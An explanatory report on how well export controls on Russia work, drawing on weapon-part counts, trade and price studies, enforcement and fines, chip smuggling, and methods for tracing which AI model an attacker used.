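
Brokers are harder to stop than to find. Investigators have found oscillators, which keep time in electronic circuits, from the Russian company Morion in several Russian missiles. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU did so in February 2025, but when Hayes wrote, Morion was still importing parts through a Chinese company that was under American sanctions but not European ones. Brokers in Hong Kong can also start again cheaply, because registering a company there doesn't require a physical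 office.

### What the counts of foreign parts can prove

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes an online database of the foreign parts it finds in weapons. DroneXL (2026) reported 5,534 parts from 190 weapons in March, and TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* reported 5,816 from 202 in early August. On 13 November 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 from 214. The average was 29 or 30 parts per weapon each time, so the total has risen mainly because analysts keep taking apart more weapons.

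Individual weapons differ widely from the average. In November Ukraine's foreign minister, quoted by h.ua, said the jet-powered Geran-5 drone contained more than 115 foreign parts and the Geran-4 more than 46. Conflict Armament Research examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shahed-type attack drones. It identified the makers of more than 1,400, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign.

Production dates are more informative than totals. A foreign chip made in 2020 may have reached Russia before the controls existed, but one made in 2024 must have arrived despite them. In March 2023, Conflict Armament Research first found parts made after the invasion. The Kyiv Independent has since obtained intelligence files listing American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts from 2024 and 2025 in Geran-2 wreckage. Parts can reach Russia quickly. IO+, a Dutch technology site, describes an Austrian sensor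 made in 2024 and shipped to Hong Kong that July, which investigators later recovered from a Russian drone.

Manufacturing dates can also suggest that a control is having an effect. Investigators dated 466 parts from one Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024. Russian companies had made 29% of the parts from 2021, but 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024. One missile isn't enough to show whether its builders ran short of foreign parts or Russia had planned the change long before.

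These counts are good evidence that foreign parts still get through, but they are a poor guide to how many, because nobody has a comparable count of the parts that Russian factories tried and failed to buy.

### Comparing controlled goods with uncontrolled ones

Trade statistics can help with that missing number, but a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading because prices rise in most years and Russian imports of almost everything fell in the first months of the war. Economists therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in prices or imports of the controlled goods with the change for similar goods outside the control. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the control, so researchers check that they did so before it began.

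*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matched the sanctions lists of 35 countries to Russian customs records. After the invasion, imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% relative to other imports. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150%. Total imports of sanctioned products were still down 27% through 2023, so rerouting had made up about half of the loss.

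Russian customs records name both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Egorov and colleagues used these records to trace roughly two-thirds of the increase in imports through friendly countries back to the sanctioning countries, probably in breach of those countries' export controls. They also found that Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their output, with similar losses along the military supply chain. The data end in December 2023 and cover thousands of products, so the 27% fall in imports is not an estimate for drone parts. Customs records would miss smuggled goods, although a check against other countries' export figures showed an even larger fall.

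*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, used other countries' export records to compare the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, and of shipments to Russia and elsewhere. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods going to other countries. Russia's price therefore rose by about 72% relative to that of other buyers (1.87 divided by 1.09).

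Prices of controlled goods from 14 exporting countries rose 75% while those of other goods stayed flat, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, gives a smaller price gap of 40% between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, probably from a different calculation in the same study.

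Researchers need data on quantities as well as values. For example, the dollar value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose by 76% while the number of bearings fell by 13%, so the average price per bearing about doubled.

Korhonen and Simola conclude that the sanctions are limiting Russia's access, and the price gap supports that conclusion. However, they calculate prices by dividing the value of a shipment by its quantity, which gives an average. If Russian factories switched to better bearings, the average price would rise even if no seller charged more for the same bearing. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French economic research centre CEPII, attributes the overall rise in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters taking bigger margins.

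The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks a narrower group of 50 product types that the coalition considers most important for Russian weapons. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to pre-war levels. China now supplies about 75% of these imports. In 2025, Russia paid China about four times as much as China's other customers did. Across all suppliers, however, Russia's premium over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war.

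Both premiums can be right because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. Suppose Chinese firms sell a part to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the world average is $3. Russia pays 300% more than the firms' usual price and 33% more than the world average. The first figure is better for judging how far sellers exploit Russia's isolation, and the second is better for judging how much the controls raise Russia's costs.

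The KSE study is descriptive and does not claim that the controls caused the premium. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021. The results depend heavily on how the researchers treat extreme prices, and the overall premium seems to have shrunk in recent months. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so the institute relies on what other countries report. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) note in the April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the United Arab Emirates does not report product-level data, although it supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023.

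Estimates of volume still vary widely. Astrov, Teti and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy*, put Russia's 2023 supply of high-priority items at between 60% and 170% of the 2021 level. At the top of that range, the controls hadn't reduced supply at all. Ito (2026), in *EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia*, confirms that direct EU exports fell sharply and at once, which hardly anyone disputes. The disagreement is about how much reached Russia by other routes.

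### What an 80% premium does to an order

A drone factory with $9 million to spend on motors can buy 90,000 at $100 each. If a control raises the price by 80%, to $180, the same money buys 50,000, about 56% as many. In general, a buyer with a fixed budget gets 1/(1 + price premium) of the original quantity.

The calculation assumes that the budget stays fixed, that the factory has no stockpile and that it cannot use a cheaper motor. The fixed budget is the weakest assumption in wartime. If the government raises the motor budget to $16.2 million, the factory gets all 90,000 motors, and the control has cost Russia $7.2 million without reducing its supply of motors.

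The effect also depends on how much of the weapon's cost comes from the controlled part. The table shows how many weapons a fixed budget buys, as a share of the original number.

| Premium on the part | Part is the whole cost | Part is 10% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 96% |
| 80% | 56% | 93% |
| 300% | 25% | 77% |

Even if the price of a small chip quadruples, a missile maker can still produce three-quarters of its previous output. Controls on such parts do serious damage only if they make the parts unavailable or unreliable. Price increases do more damage when they apply to motors and batteries, which make up much more of a small drone's cost.

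The same calculation gives no reduction for a freely downloaded model, because an 80% premium adds nothing to a price of zero. The user also needs only one copy, so there is no larger order to cut back. A control on chips could still make the model more expensive to run. At an 80% premium, somebody who spends a fixed amount on rented computing would get 56% as much of it, but somebody running a small model on a laptop they already own would be unaffected.

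### Checks, fines and smuggled chips

Part of the premium pays sellers for their risk, which depends on how often anyone checks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has long estimated that inspectors examine under 2% of shipping containers worldwide. In 2023 BIS completed around 1,500 checks on foreign buyers, when it was handling roughly 40,000 licence applications a year. Even if every check had concerned a licensed export, that would be about one check for every 27 applications, and most dual-use goods leave the United States without a licence.

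When inspections are rare, illegal exports can be profitable despite heavy fines. Suppose a Chinese seller charges a Russian buyer $187,000 for goods that normally sell for $100,000, and Chinese law allows a fine of ten times the sale. If inspectors catch 2% of such sales, fines average $37,400 per sale, well below the extra $87,000 the seller receives. Inspectors would have to catch almost 5% before the seller lost money on average. The actual rate is probably below 2%, since an inspector who opens a container still has to recognise the violation.

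Newsroom America, relaying CSIS, reported in October that US export-control fines had tripled compared with recent averages. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending bills could raise fines further. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, is concerned with the burden this puts on companies trying to comply. Larger fines may deter careless firms, but firms that get less guidance are more likely to break a rule by accident. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes a bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts to the bureau, which enforces the controls.

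Smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips is the most prominent recent test of American enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of the chips, in which workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Dille reports that Nvidia widened its own controls on 30 November, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress (*Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). PBS News reports that Huang now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Newsweek reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

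### Finding out which model somebody used

Nvidia also makes the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras. Ukrainian investigators found one in an upgraded Shahed, according to DroneXL, and another in a new Russian cruise missile, according to TechRadar. Nvidia can look up the board's sale, but a model file stored on it has no serial number because every copy of an open-weight model is identical.

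If investigators can still read the storage after the crash, they can calculate the model file's hash, a short number derived from its entire contents, and compare it with the hash of the published model. An exact match identifies an unaltered copy. Fine-tuning changes the hash completely but usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so investigators can compare the weights instead.

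The results of such comparisons can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used statistical patterns in the weights to argue that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied the claim.

Investigators can sometimes question a model without having access to its file, for example when it runs behind a criminal's chatbot. Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed in *LLMmap* (2024) that as few as eight well-chosen questions could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Developers can also train a model to give a set reply to a secret phrase, and Jiashu Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that this fingerprint can survive fine-tuning.

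In June 2024, an unintended marker exposed a copied AI model. Two Stanford students and a colleague had released a model that could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo strips, and it made the same mistakes as a model that a Chinese team had trained on its own unpublished scans. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

Investigators who have only a phishing e-mail or a piece of malicious code are in a much weaker position. Some developers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but anyone running an open-weight model controls the software that chooses the words and can usually leave the watermark out.

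Logs are the best evidence for hosted models because the provider can link a request to an account, though the account may belong to a reseller. For an open-weight model, the download site may have a record of who downloaded the file, but that person can pass it to anyone. Police will often learn more by seizing an attacker's computer or getting records from a company that rented out the hardware.

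Identifying the model therefore doesn't reveal a supply chain. In the missile case, a part led to a distributor and three wholesalers, whereas a model fingerprint leads back to a public download page. Identifying the model can still inform the decision about the next release. But if a developer gives weights only to vetted users, it could mark each copy slightly differently, and a leaked copy would point to the user who received it.

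### Signs that a control is failing

A new trade route is usually the earliest sign of diversion. In 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million worth of certain electronic components, navigation devices and cameras from India each month. Risinger and colleagues found that these purchases reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. The US Treasury reportedly warned India's banks in July, and by September purchases had fallen back to $7 million. The warning probably explains much of the fall. A surge like this shouldn't count as a control's failure if officials notice it within months and can close the route.

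Unchanged prices are a worse sign, because they suggest that sellers see little risk and buyers have alternatives. Russia pays its non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price for one group of controlled goods, which includes wireless and satellite-navigation equipment. Russia may be buying cheaper versions, but regulators should still examine that group more closely.

Substitution is the hardest sign to interpret. In 2021 Russia bought static converters, which change the form of an electric current, about equally from China and the coalition countries. By 2023 Chinese suppliers had replaced nearly all the coalition's sales, and in 2025 they provided 95% of reported exports. The control had closed a market to Western firms without depriving Russia of converters. Hong Kong filled much of the gap in processors, which could mean that Western chips were still reaching Russia by a longer route.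 Regulators can respond to rerouting with better tracing, but they could do little about the converters without China's cooperation.

China's control on legged robots starts on 29 December, so researchers have an unusually good chance to measure its effect from the beginning. Unitree's large B2 will need a licence, while its small Go2 probably won't. Researchers could record foreign prices and sales of both now and check next year whether the B2's price has risen relative to the Go2's. Buyers who can't get a B2 may order Go2s instead, which would raise the Go2's price and hide part of the effect, so a third robot from outside China would be a useful extra comparison.

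For an AI model, the most useful measurement is the time between a developer's decision to withhold the weights and the release of a comparable model that anyone can download. Nobody recorded the equivalent delay for encryption.
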